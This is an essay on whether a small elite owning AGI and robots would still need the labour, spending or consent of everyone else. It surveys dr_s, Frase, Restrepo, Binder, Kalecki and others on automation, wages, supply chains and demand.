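# Whether an elite with advanced AI would need anything beyond energy and materials, and what would follow for everyone else

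## The claim and the premises it rests on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do all or nearly all the mental work people do. Combined with capable robots, it could do most physical work too. Some writers conclude that a small group of owners who controlled such machines would need only energy and scarce materials to live as well as they liked, and that the work and spending of everyone else, the non-owners, would be of no use to them. A non-owner's main asset today is usually labour.

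Labour is the work people do for pay. Capital is what they work with, such as machines, buildings, software and, on a loose definition, land. Workers receive wages and the owners of capital receive profits and rents. The two sides have argued over the split for as long as there have been factories, but they have needed each other, because a loom makes no cloth without a weaver. Weavers also buy cloth, which adds to final demand, the spending on goods for consumption or investment. Final demand excludes spending on inputs, such as yarn, that a firm uses up in making something else. People without work can still add to final demand if they receive transfers, which are income they do no work in return for. Transfers include pensions, charity and a universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone.

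### Ten thousand owners

*The benevolence of the butcher* (dr_s, 2023), a pseudonymous post on LessWrong, a forum about AI and reasoning, states the claim most plainly. Its title refers to Adam Smith's observation that we get our dinner from the butcher's self-interest, not his kindness. On this view, the prosperity of ordinary people in market economies has been a by-product of the rich pursuing wealth. The rich could get richer only through other people's work and spending, so they had to put up with other people doing fairly well.

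According to dr_s, capital has so far been a multiplier of labour, so no amount of it can produce anything without workers. If L is human labour and m is the factor by which capital multiplies it, output is m × L. If machines can replace workers and do an amount of work R, output becomes m × (L + R), and production can continue even when L is zero.

dr_s then imagines that some 10,000 people own all the AGI and robots, because they alone control the infrastructure it runs on and keep the software closed. They can trade machine-made goods among themselves and leave everyone else to fend for themselves, and dr_s sees nothing unstable in the arrangement. The discussion under the post fills in the picture: companies mine with robots, other companies make luxuries with robots, and the state keeps order with a robot army. An owner who produces some good A has a choice. He can pay taxes to fund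 a UBI, whose recipients spend it on A, or he can swap all of his A for the B, C and D that other owners make. Suppose the tax is $100. The state gives it to a non-owner, the non-owner buys $100 worth of A, and the owner is back where he began in money and $100 short in goods. Why, dr_s asks in effect, would he bother?

The figure of 10,000 is only an illustration. The assumption that AGI levels off at about human ability or slightly below matters more, though dr_s states it outright only in the comments. Such an AGI could do the work but couldn't outwit the whole species. The claim that an elite would need only energy and materials seems to have no single author. dr_s's list of robot mines, luxury makers and armies is probably the closest anyone has come to it.

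### Earlier and later versions

The worry is much older than current AI. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for *Wired*, Joy (2000) reprinted a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who had killed three people with his bombs. Joy had found it in a preprint of a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In its scenario, machines do everything better than people and a tiny elite keeps control of them, so human work is unnecessary and the masses are "superfluous, a useless burden on the system". Joy, then chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, thought Kaczynski was criminally insane but that his reasoning was worth confronting.

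A version from the political left followed in Peter Frase's *Four Futures* (2012), published in the magazine *Jacobin*. Frase asked what might come after capitalism if machines took over production, and sorted the answers by whether resources are abundant or scarce and whether society is equal or hierarchical. He called the combination of scarcity and hierarchy exterminism, a future in which the rich have no use for the poor and some reason to fear them. In his 2016 book, quoted in a review by Szetela, he wrote that the poor become "merely a danger and an inconvenience".

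The rich in Frase's account already had drones and private military contractors to protect their fortresses. In March 2014 the economics blogger Noah Smith (2014) based his whole case in *The Robot Lords and the end of People Power* on such weapons, arguing that cheap robot armies would free the rich from fearing the majority as well as from needing it. The following year the automation writer Martin Ford raised the possibility that a plutocracy might withdraw into gated communities or elite cities guarded by military robots (Common Dreams, 2015). Ford also held that an economy with only rich consumers would stall, since the rich spend a smaller share of their income. A commentary that the think tank IEET published on his book in July 2015 questioned this and suggested that, if such an economy did not stall, Smith's robot lords were a likely result.

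By 2025 and 2026, people who build AI were discussing parts of the claim in public. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned in 2025 that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he described AI as "a general labor substitute for humans" and worried separately about a handful of people operating a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He was listing dangers to avert, and did not claim that the owners of AI would need no one. Others have made the full claim, including the LessWrong writer cousin_it, who argues in *An AI economy won't need humans to provide demand* (2026) that AI companies could do all the buying as well as all the producing.

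### The argument in steps

These versions differ in tone and in what they leave unsaid. Put together, they come to something like this:

1. Machines can do all the work the owners need.
2. The owners need no mass of customers.
3. The owners want nothing that only other people can supply.
4. The owners need no public for protection, revenue or consent.
5. The owners control the AI and the resources it runs on.

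Therefore non-owners become economically unnecessary to the owners.

Premise 1 requires less than it may seem to, which makes the argument easier to defend. Machines need to take over only the jobs on which 10,000 households and their machines depend, not every job. The premise could hold even if a country doctor whose patients are all non-owners kept her practice for life. It still covers a lot of work, though, because those households would expect things such as chips, medicines, power stations and robots to repair the robots, each of which depends on a long chain of suppliers.

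Premise 1 is about what machines can do, while premise 3 is about what owners want. An owner may want a human chef even if a machine cooks just as well. Premise 2 is that production doesn't need paying customers, which is a claim about how economies work and has little to do with anyone's preferences.

Premise 5 matters because non-owners who also had good AI and some land to use it on could look after themselves, and would have little reason to care whether the owners needed them. Controlling the software would not be enough to prevent this. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, remarked in reply to dr_s that the owners would also have to own or steal the natural resources, since otherwise the rest of the world would just build AGI later. Under cousin_it's post, commenter Vladimir Nesov objected that machines that didn't need human workers wouldn't need human billionaires either.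 An argument about human owners has to rule out this objection somehow, and dr_s does so by assuming that AGI levels off near human ability.

dr_s looked for ways out, and most of them amount to breaking one of the premises on purpose. A society might build AGI and forbid robotics, which would defeat premise 1 by leaving food, minerals and steel to human hands. dr_s finds it odd that automation should end by sending people back to the fields and mines to stay relevant, and doubts that a society unable to stop itself from building AGI would stop at robots. AI systems might go on needing fresh human judgements to keep their values in line with ours, so that rating statements became a living of sorts. Or everyone might hold a piece of a cryptographic key without which the AGI accepts no orders, which would defeat premise 5. Here dr_s is criticising a proposal by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI,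 to pay all Americans an income from a common fund of shares. Shares are only paper, dr_s objects, if a few people command the machines. The key would give the public actual control, though someone would have to design it so that no single holder could freeze the country, and it would do little for people abroad. None of these ideas fully satisfied dr_s.

The premises can also be only slightly wrong. If the owners need 50,000 technicians whom no machine can replace, Premise 1 is false and those technicians have strong bargaining power, but the conclusion still holds for nearly everyone else. To refute the argument for the general public, a critic has to show that the owners need large numbers of people, or that the few they need would side with the rest.

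### Three senses of "need"

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "need". To say that the owners need other people may mean that they would die without them, that they would lose their position because somebody would take their property or power, or only that they would pay for something other people provide. Borretti, in *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, writes that even the most powerful people today depend on others "to survive, and to maintain their quality of life", and that those others can in effect veto the political order by withdrawing their work. This combines all three senses, which is harmless when describing the present because all three are true today. With AGI, some could remain true while others became false.

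Random Developer, another commenter under cousin_it's post, considers it settled that robots will build yachts for the billionaires without any workers. If the question is survival, yachts hardly matter, because an owner whose machines grow his food and treat his illnesses can live without a yacht or anyone to build one.

A yacht owner's position depends less on the yacht itself than on what protects his ownership of it. He keeps the yacht only as long as other people cannot or will not take it, which today depends on a crew that does not mutiny, a coastguard that answers his calls and a court that recognises his title. If machines did all of these jobs and obeyed him, he would need nobody. But if even one job still required a willing person, he would need that person's loyalty, and perhaps the goodwill of the public that person belongs to.

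Robots can build the hull, but the owner may still want a human captain, a human cook or guests to impress. Frase thought that hiring people for personal service might become a mark of status precisely because machines had made it unnecessary, as in the great households of nineteenth-century England. Rushkoff, in *When AIs become consumers*, likewise describes an elite that keeps a few human servants while AIs do both the work and the consuming. The owner may also chiefly want a longer yacht than his neighbour's, which would make it a positional good, one he values for the rank it gives him over others. The other 9,999 owners may be enough of an audience for that.

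So the same yacht may need no people, a reliable coastguard, or a cook and a captain, depending on what one means by need. The distinction matters most to the cook, who earns a wage because she is wanted but has little hold over her employer if he can do without her. Borretti observes that if all the world's podcasters, personal chefs and craft brewers went on strike, nothing much would happen, whereas truck drivers can halt an economy by striking. A future with plenty of jobs of the first kind might have full employment and still leave people with no way to press demands.

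### Unnecessary, poor and dead

The argument's conclusion is that the owners would not need non-owners. It takes further premises to conclude that non-owners would be destitute, and others to conclude that they would die. Several of the authors above move quickly from one claim to the next.

People whose labour is no longer needed do not necessarily become poor. Many retired people, for example, live comfortably on savings and transfers. Borretti goes further and calls the retired generation the most powerful group in every Western country. dr_s would answer that the old owe their pensions to a time when workers could strike and riot, and that pensions might not last once workers lose that leverage. Non-owners whom the owners ignored could also, in principle, go on farming, building and trading with one another much as they do now.

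For them to be poor, then, they must lack capital of their own, receive little in transfers, and be unable to get the land, energy and materials they would need to supply themselves. In Smith's account, they could be shut out of these resources by force, with robot swarms guarding all the farms and mines. They could also be priced out. Joy quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected robot industries in a completely free market to compete for matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford the necessities of life. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* makes a related argument about pay. If production depends on some scarce factor that investment cannot quickly expand, each additional machine worker adds less, and wages fall towards the cost of keeping a machine running. That cost is probably below the subsistence wage, the lowest on which a human worker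 can stay alive.

Both accounts leave room for transfers. Moravec thought that taxes on robot industry could keep human beings "in high style", perhaps for a long while. The investor Vinod Khosla attached a similar condition to Elon Musk's forecast that money will cease to matter. He said it will come true "only if the politics permits this great abundance" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*).

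The conclusion that everyone else would die, rather than just be poor, needs still more premises. Frase reaches extermination only after adding scarce resources and a rigid hierarchy to full automation, and after the elite has considered buying the poor off, which might lead them to demand more, and retreating behind walls, which might not hold. If resources are abundant, the same elite and superfluous workers form a different society in his account. He calls it rentism, and in it the rich charge licence fees for everything and worry about whether the public can pay them. Kaczynski also allowed for more than one outcome. A ruthless elite might kill the masses, a humane one might discourage them from having children, and a soft-hearted one would keep them fed, healthy and occupied with hobbies, a condition he compared to that of domestic animals. For a country like the United States, dr_s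 expects a slow decline in which people outside the automated economy lose their importance and then either die off or live on very little, while robot soldiers brutally put down anyone who revolts. dr_s compares this to what happened to Native Americans, who were divided, pushed into enclaves and starved of resources.

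## Whether machines could do all the work the owners need

Suppose one of dr_s's 10,000 owners orders a new motor yacht. A yard has to weld the hull, lay the cables and fit the engines. The engine maker needs castings, bearings, fuel injectors and electronic controllers, and the controllers need chips. Chip plants use lithography machines to print patterns on very pure silicon, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced machines. The hull needs steel, so somebody has to mine iron ore and coal and run a furnace. All these places need electricity, which takes power stations, transformers and a lot of copper. The copper comes from another mine, where the excavator also needs a diesel engine and electronic controllers.

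The chain is therefore circular. A self-sufficient machine economy is a set of machines that can run, repair and reproduce itself from raw materials and energy, without people. Energy and materials would be enough for the owners only if they had such an economy. A yard full of robot welders isn't self-sufficient if a human technician has to repair them, or if their gearboxes come from a factory with human staff. Giving up luxuries such as yachts wouldn't help much, because medicines, food and the AI itself depend on many of the same mines, chip plants and power stations. A warehouse full of spare parts might last the rest of an old owner's life, but his heirs would run out.

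### How many people the chain takes today

Marginal Revolution's *How many people are needed to maintain current living standards?* (2010) quotes the science-fiction writer Charles Stross's guess that maintaining the existing level of technology takes between 100 million and one billion people. The upper figure is roughly the population of North America, the European Union, Japan, Taiwan and the industrial zones of China. He justified the lower figure by the number of specialities. Civil aviation alone might need half a million people, and a field with only 500 experts needs about 20 trainees a year, as well as extra trainees to replace those who drop out and universities to teach them. Tyler Cowen, the economist who put the question to the blog's readers, thought that people in a world of one billion, mostly from rich countries, would be about 15% poorer, partly because very poor countries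 also supply valuable raw materials.

The economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q (2025), notes in *A billion people would be plenty to sustain civilisation* that in the second half of the twentieth century the rich countries of the OECD made nearly everything a modern economy requires, apart from some raw materials. Their combined population did not reach one billion until 1980. He did a similar calculation for the United States, adding the foreigners who make its imports and the people who serve those foreigners, and got about 600 million. He offers both figures as upper bounds on the population needed. A commenter on his post bet that half a million to a million people could manage with the right automation, but gave no calculation.

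Most of the 600 million grow food, build houses, teach children and do other work for one another, and 10,000 households would need far less of everything. But a supply chain doesn't shrink in proportion to its number of customers, since a plant that makes advanced chips for a small town needs much the same equipment and skills as one that makes them for a continent. Stross's reasoning also depends on the fact that human experts take decades to train and then retire, whereas an owner could copy a machine that had learned the job. His figure is therefore a better guide to how many different skills the machines would have to master than to how many machines the owners would need.

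### Wages when AI can do everything

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Yale economist Pascual Restrepo works out what would happen to jobs and pay if machines did master all of those skills. He wrote it as a chapter for a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) volume, and he discloses that he sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.

His model starts with a single kind of work, say bookkeeping. The amount that gets done is

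X = L + Q/α

where L is human labour, Q is the computing power, or compute, that goes into the job, and α is the compute it takes to replace one unit of human work. For many jobs today α is infinite, which means that no amount of compute will do them. In the model, AGI arrives when α has become finite for every job. It may still be very large, as perhaps for a therapist, and then employers might prefer to leave the job to people. Restrepo's other main assumption is that the total stock of compute keeps growing without limit.

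He divides work into two kinds. Work is a bottleneck if output can't keep growing without more of it, or if its value rises without limit. His examples include producing energy, feeding people, logistics and maintaining infrastructure. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed amount while the rest of the economy grows, and its price won't rise without limit. He suggests crafts, hospitality and the work of judges and academic economists as examples.

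In the long run machines do all the bottleneck work. If only people could do some essential job, the number of workers would stay more or less fixed while everything else grew with the stock of compute. The shortage of workers would get worse every year, and at some point it would be worth using compute to do the job, however much it took. Restrepo argues that machines would do even the work people are relatively better at, although trade theory might seem to suggest that each would specialise. When one trading partner is much larger than the other, the large one makes both goods and sets their relative prices, and the machines would be the large partner.

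Once machines do every bottleneck, total output settles into the form

Y = A(Q + H)

plus a limited contribution from supplementary work that only people do. H is human skill, counted as the amount of compute that could replace it, and A is the output that a unit of compute yields. Output is now linear in both compute and labour, so that each adds to the total separately, much as in dr_s's sum of human and robot work, and taking away the workers costs only H. "Today, if half of us stopped working, the economy would collapse," Restrepo writes. In the world he models, we would not be missed.

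The same calculation limits wages. If an AI can do an hour of bookkeeping for $2 of compute, employers will pay a bookkeeper up to $2 for that hour, because hiring her frees $2 of compute for something else, but they won't pay more. The limit also applies to any jobs that only people still do, because people keep those jobs by charging less than the compute would cost.

The share of all income that goes to workers tends to zero, but this doesn't mean that wages do. Suppose 100 workers earn $2 an hour each, and the owners' compute earns $200 an hour, so the workers receive half of all income. When the stock of compute has grown a hundredfold and earns $20,000 an hour, the workers receive about 1%. Each still earns $2 an hour, though their work is now much less important to the economy.

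The $2 figure doesn't show how much workers could buy. Restrepo proves that workers as a group would earn at least as much in real terms as before AGI, because they could always form a separate economy and go on producing as they do now. The proof assumes that labour and compute are the only scarce resources, and it fails if workers in that separate economy have to bid against the owners of machines for land and energy.

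The model's treatment of physical work is its weakest part when applied to the owners' supply chain. Restrepo assumes that computers can control whatever machinery a job requires, and uses Q for compute and energy together, but says very little about the robots. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) separates physical from mental work, based on the old observation in robotics that a toddler's movements are harder for machines than an accountant's sums. In its numerical example, machines take over mental work after about 11.5 years and physical work only after about 92. Those dates depend almost entirely on the chosen numbers. The example assumes that physical work takes ten million times as much compute as mental work, and that compute grows by only 22% a year. If compute doubled every year instead, the gap of 80 years would shrink to about 23. The example's starting figure for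 the world's AI compute is also some three million times lower than the total Restrepo uses for all computers. The example is more useful for the order of events it suggests, since AI that can design the yacht may arrive well before a robot that can build it.

### When machines do 95% of the steps

Machines may do nearly all the work for a long time before they can do all of it, and the people who do the rest could be very well paid. Economists explain this with the O-ring model, which Michael Kremer published in 1993 and named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. The model describes processes in which every step has to go right. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the example of a cook who follows most of a recipe but not all of it.

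*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the idea to machines that take over some steps and leave others to people. The quality of the product is the quality of all the steps multiplied together. Suppose there are 20 steps and people do each at 90% of perfect quality. The result is 0.9 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 12%. If machines take over 19 steps and do them at 99%, the result rises to about 74%. If the remaining worker then improves her step from 90% to 99%, she adds about 7 percentage points. The same improvement would have added little more than 1 before the machines came, so it is now about six times as valuable. She can also spend the whole day on one step instead of dividing it among 20. The paper concludes that labour income can rise under partial automation, and that forecasts that simply add up the tasks AI can do will overstate how many people it displaces.

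She also gains leverage over production, because if she leaves her step undone, the product of the 20 qualities is zero, however well the machines do the other 19. Suppose that half of the people in Stross's lower figure of 100 million work, and that machines do 95% of that work. The rest would still take 2.5 million people, and no yacht could be finished without them.

Whether the last workers could use their position depends on how hard they are to replace. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, points out that people whose jobs disappear can move to the jobs that remain. If people must still do one task in 20, production can grow 20-fold before it runs short of workers, and if it does grow that much, there is work for everybody. But ten thousand households don't want 20 times as many goods, and if production stayed the same, there would be 20 applicants for every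 remaining job. The last workers would then have real leverage only if their skill took years to learn, or if they and the other applicants acted together.

In Restrepo's model, too, a worker with a scarce skill earns a premium until machines can do every essential part of her work. How quickly she loses it depends on what had prevented automation. If compute was scarce, automation spreads and pay adjusts gradually as compute becomes cheaper. If an algorithm was missing, pay can fall suddenly when somebody finds it. A very high wage is also a reason to look for such an algorithm, so the owners could be trying hardest to replace the workers they pay most.

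### Whether the bottlenecks would last

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, expects the last steps that need humans to slow economic growth for a long time. He calls these steps weak links. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but somebody must still decide which matrix to invert. Growth accelerates only once machines have taken over the vast majority of such links. If software accounted for 2% of an economy, even unlimited free software would make that economy only about 2% richer, because everything else would still take as long as before.

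Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, look for this pattern in US data. They find that productivity has grown mainly because machines have improved. On individual tasks, the productivity of capital has risen at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of labour. A task's productivity therefore grows faster once machines take it over, but the tasks that improve more slowly hold back overall growth. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reports that in Jones and Tonetti's simulations, output is about 4% higher by 2040 and explosive growth might become visible some time after 2100. Jones and Tonetti warn in their March 2026 draft that the numbers may change.

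Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks economists are wrong to treat AGI as one more round of ordinary automation. He argues that they are trained to sort everything into labour and capital, and that AGI fits neither. By AGI he means chips, software, electricity and perhaps remote-controlled robots that can do what ambitious adults do, including founding companies and learning new trades. Like labour, it would keep finding new things worth doing however much of it there was, but like a manufactured good, it would get cheaper as people made more of it. Its price would never settle, because cheaper AGI would do more work, including making more AGI. Ordinary automation needs engineers to design a machine for each new task, whereas AGI as Byrnes describes it would do that design work itself. If one component ran short, it would redesign the product to do without it.

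Several of Byrnes's readers replied that economists know how to model growth and moving equilibria, and that they differ from him mainly in what they expect AI to be able to do. Byrnes partly agrees. He objects to economists who never consider AGI, or who rule it out because nothing like it has happened in an economy before, but not to those who accept that AGI would change everything and doubt that it is coming. His objection doesn't apply to Restrepo, who assumes AGI from the first page.

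The dispute is thus less about economics than about how AI will develop. If AGI can by definition learn any job, no human skill can remain a bottleneck for good, and only energy, materials and time can slow the machines down. Jones and Tonetti extrapolate from decades in which no such system existed, which is reasonable only if AI keeps developing as earlier machines did. Their results also concern national growth, but an owner with a working supply chain doesn't need explosive growth. He needs the last bottleneck in that chain removed, and their argument doesn't rule this out, though it suggests that he may have to wait.

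### How fast the machines could reproduce themselves

Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, has calculated how fast American industry could grow if it put all its output into expanding itself, with robots and computers in place of workers and no other new technology. He uses input-output analysis, based on government tables that record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others and what equipment and buildings each one uses.

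The cost of robots turns out to matter little. A humanoid contains much the same kinds of parts as a car, and Binder assumes that mass production could bring its cost down to $30,000. If it works around the clock in place of people who earn $30 an hour, it pays for itself in about six weeks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, uses more cautious figures and gets just under six months. By Binder's numbers, mental work is even cheaper to replace, since a server that costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, would replace over a hundred people. That figure depends on the brain's computing power, for which plausible estimates span a factor of 10,000. But even if robot bodies cost ten times as much and each job took ten times the compute, the economy would still double in about two years.

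*The AI Industrial Explosion*, the series in which Binder sets out the full calculation, adds one obstacle at a time. Its growth rates convert to the following doubling times in years:

| Obstacles included so far | Plants run day and night, with normal stoppages | Plants never stop |
|---|---|---|
| None: labour is free | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Cost of robots and computers | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Dearer mining and a switch from fossil fuels | 1.0 | 0.6 |
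| Delays in construction and delivery | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Part of the output goes to consumption | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Oil is the resource most likely to run short, since an economy that grew fourfold would use up most of what is left. Metals are a smaller problem because mining is only about 1% of output, so its costs could rise substantially without slowing the rest of the economy much. The detailed depletion estimates are in appendices that Binder calls less polished and wrote with heavy help from an AI.

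If all this is right, the claim that the owners would need only energy and materials becomes almost literally true. They wouldn't even need continued growth, because an industry that can double in a year or two could replace its worn-out parts with a fraction of its capacity and use the rest for the owners' consumption. But the tables show proportions, not minimum sizes. Nobody can build a thousandth of a chip plant, so a small elite might have to run an industrial base far larger than its own consumption required. The calculation also assumes full automation, so it isn't evidence for premise 1. A forum user who shared an interview with Binder from Forethought's podcast made a similar complaint, that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. Binder himself describes economists' forecasts of slow growth as implicit predictions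 that full automation won't happen. Those predictions may be right, but they are claims about technology. On legal limits, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers robots that multiply as fast as fruit flies, then concedes that fruit flies "don't care about property rights" or planning approval.

Today's economy could not switch over at once either. *The AI Industrial Explosion* notes that the United States makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery and metal. Machinery is about 1% of output now and would be about 17% in the fastest-growing version of the economy. Binder expects total production to take several years to double at first, and electricity production about four. Meanwhile, investors would outbid one another for machine tools and construction workers, and he finds it plausible that factory employment would rise. Workers' bargaining power might peak during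 the years when they were building their replacements.

### How far automation had come by late 2026

Binder wrote in August 2026 that current systems, despite rapid progress, were "not close to AGI". His own attempts to automate his job had failed, and he compared watching Anthropic's Claude run a small shop to watching a child run a lemonade stand. Yet the same systems had begun to produce original proofs of long-standing open problems in mathematics, and he said researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code. The claim about code relies heavily on the companies' own reports. Coding is also only part of a researcher's job, since someone still has to decide which experiments are worth running.

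Offices have adopted generative AI quickly, and Binder notes that it has spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did. The drawings, control software and invoices are therefore the parts of the work on a yacht that are closest to automation.

Automating the work of yards, foundries and mines is much further away. Industrial robot arms have been stronger and more precise than human ones for over half a century, but they couldn't see or think, so engineers had to program every movement in advance. That was worth the great expense when a factory needed the same weld thousands of times, but not for repairs, where every job is different. Newer systems learn from recordings of people operating robots by remote control, and they can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. A child-sized humanoid from Unitree costs about $13,500, and Tesla has reportedly set a target of $20,000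 for Optimus, which is as big as an adult. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion*, last revised in May, still puts the cost of humanoids in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars and describes robot production as near zero compared with what an automated economy would need.

Every robot and every data centre needs chips. The plants that make them employ people and buy their lithography machines from ASML, which also employs people and buys lenses and lasers from specialist suppliers. A robot able to take over the work at ASML would, at least at first, have to run on chips that people had made.

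## Whether the owners need a public that buys things

If machines eventually took over the work at ASML and everywhere else in the chain, the owners could make whatever they liked, but many people would expect the arrangement to break down for lack of customers. In *Who’s Gonna Buy All the AI Stuff?*, Robert Reich (2026), a former US labor secretary, writes that when he asks people in the AI business who will buy their products once AI has destroyed millions of jobs, they have no answer. He argues that people without pay can't afford what AI makes, and that AI companies are worth little without paying customers. He thinks shorter working hours wouldn't help, because a four-day week will come with four days' pay. His remedies include a UBI funded by high taxes on corporate profits, and a public fund that owns half of all AI shares and pays everyone a dividend. He hopes the leaders of AI companies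 will bring this about once they realise how much they need a public with money to spend.

That hope appeals to the owners' self-interest, so it matters whether they need a public that buys things. Reich also predicts that profits will go to an ever smaller circle of owners. Those profits require sales, and if hardly anyone else can buy, the owners' main customers would have to be other owners. Premise 2 therefore depends on whether the owners could live by selling to one another.

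### Lions and twigs

cousin_it argues that people who ask who will buy the products overlook why sellers want customers, which is to get something in return. Lions would eat anyone's spare food, for example, but they give almost nothing back. An AI company can be a useful customer because it uses energy much as a person uses food and does jobs for other companies in return, possibly with fewer resources than a person would need. cousin_it compares the humans in such an economy to small animals living beside an automated factory. If they offered the factory's owner twigs to leave them their water, he would refuse, because he can use the water to make goods that other companies will buy for much more than the twigs are worth.

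The comparison to lions is unfair to most shoppers today, who pay with money they earned by doing something useful, but it better fits shoppers who live entirely on transfers. A single grocer would gladly sell to people whose income comes from a tax on chip makers, but dr_s's point about the $100 tax still holds for the owners as a group.

### A small economy without wages

Imagine an economy with no government or foreign trade that makes goods worth 100 a year. Goods for workers, such as bread and bus rides, make up 60 of this, owners' luxuries 20, and new machines 20. Every industry pays 60% of its revenue in wages, and workers spend everything they earn. The owners receive the remaining 40 and spend half on luxuries and half on machines, so all the goods are sold.

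Then machines replace all the workers. The table shows what happens if the owners at first spend exactly as before, and if they later put the idle factories to other uses. For simplicity, prices stay the same.

| | People do the work | Machines replace them | Owners reuse the factories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods for workers | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Luxuries for owners | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| New machines | 20 | 20 | 60 |
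| Total output | 100 | 40 | 100 |
| Wages | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Owners' income | 40 | 40 | 100 |

In the second column, output has fallen by 60%, but the owners' total income is still 40. The bakers and bus companies have lost their profits of 24, while the makers of luxuries and machines now keep the 24 they used to pay in wages. Some owners are therefore ruined and others do very well.

The Polish economist Michał Kalecki showed that this result is no accident of the numbers. In *The Marxian equations of reproduction and modern economics* (1968), he divides the economy into the same three industries and assumes, as above, that workers don't save. Whatever employers pay in wages then comes back to them as a group when the workers go shopping. What remains is

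P = I + C

where P is total profit before wear and tear, I is what the owners invest and C is what they consume. Workers' spending doesn't appear in the equation. It affects how much the economy produces, and which owners get the profits, but not how much profit there is in total.

The third column shows the economy that cousin_it describes, in which nobody earns a wage. The makers of luxuries take in 40 and the makers of machines take in 60, and each group spends two-fifths of its income on luxuries and the rest on machines. The luxury makers buy 16 of luxuries and 24 of machines, and the machine makers buy 24 of luxuries and 36 of machines. Together they buy all 40 of the luxuries and all 60 of the machines.

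The owners can repeat this the following year on a larger scale. Suppose it takes 300 worth of machines to produce 100 a year, and a tenth of the machines wear out annually. Of the 60 in new machines, 30 replace the old ones and 30 are extra, so output rises to 110. The owners must then find a use for 110, and for 121 the year after that. This can continue as long as the owners want to keep buying, but the arithmetic doesn't establish whether they will.

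### Machines that make machines

Marxist economists were arguing more than a century ago about whether capitalism needs workers to buy what it produces. Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky, an economist in the Russian Empire, claimed in the 1890s that it need never run out of customers, however little its workers consumed. He started from Marx's tables of how a society divides each year's output between consumer goods and the machines and materials for further production. He argued that if industries expand in the right proportions, each new product creates the purchasing power to buy another, and that crises occur only when the proportions are wrong. Even when a machine replaces a worker, he said, growing demand elsewhere makes up for what the worker no longer buys. Bukharin (1925) quotes this passage against him in *Imperialism and the Accumulation of Capital*.

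Rosa Luxemburg, the Polish-German revolutionary, thought it absurd that machine production could be independent of consumption. In *The Accumulation of Capital*, she objects that the only proof offered is Marx's tables with different figures in them. Such an economy can expand indefinitely on paper, but that doesn't mean a real one will. She also quotes Karl Kautsky, another Marxist, who pointed out that hundreds of firms may have a part in making one shirt, including those that supply the raw cotton, the rails and the steam engines. Someone who looked only at the country that made the rails might think its industry had nothing to do with clothes.

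Kautsky's shirt example works well against the claim that consumption doesn't matter at all, but less well against dr_s's scenario, in which the 10,000 owners do consume. Their machines make steel for robots that dig ore for more steel, but this production eventually supplies the owners with goods such as yachts. Kautsky's argument requires someone to use the final product, but it doesn't require millions of consumers.

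Kalecki returned to the dispute in a 1967 essay, now in the *Collected Works of Michal Kalecki* (1991), and concluded that both sides had made serious mistakes. Tugan-Baranovsky had shown that investment could absorb whatever people didn't consume, but then assumed that it would. In Kalecki's example, the stock of capital grows by 4% a year and another 3% wears out, so investment has to equal 7% of the stock. As long as the owners invest that much, they sell everything and have no reason to stop. If they become slightly more cautious and invest 6%, investment is about 14% lower, and in time profits, wages and sales fall by the same proportion relative to the stock of capital. With so much equipment idle, even 6% looks like too much, and the owners cut back again. Kalecki saw no reason why growth should recover by itself. The economy might only replace what wore out, unless something such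 as a new technology gave investors a reason to expand.

Luxemburg's mistake was to write as if capitalists jointly refused to invest because there was no market for their surplus. Kalecki replied that although capitalists act together in many ways, they "do not invest as a class". If they did, they might invest just as Tugan-Baranovsky had prescribed. *Short note on the supermultiplier* (2020) describes this as a tacit pact to invest whatever surplus the capitalists don't consume, and says that they can't be expected to keep to it.

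Kalecki's objection is about separate firms, each of which can decide how much to invest but has to guess how much the others will buy. Ten thousand owners would find it easier to agree on a pact than all the world's capitalists, but one who owned only copper mines would still suffer if the others lost confidence and cancelled their orders. An owner with a complete, self-sufficient machine economy wouldn't have this problem. He would sell nothing, so he would need no buyers, and if he wanted a yacht, his machines would build it. They might stand idle when he wanted nothing more, but that wouldn't harm him.

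### Fish and coconuts

The owners might stop wanting more goods much sooner than the third column of the table assumes. Economists call this satiation, the point at which a person wants no more of a good at any price. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas works out what would follow if satiation were common among the rich. He begins with an island of 100 workers and 10 owners. The workers catch fish and pick coconuts with the owners' nets and ladders, and each owner eats 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day and wants no more. When somebody invents a net that needs no fisherman, the fishermen switch to picking coconuts, and everyone may be better off because fish are cheaper. Then somebody invents a machine that picks coconuts. The workers now earn nothing and buy nothing, so the only remaining demand is the owners' 200 items a day. The machines could produce 10,000, but nobody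 has a reason to make more than the owners want.

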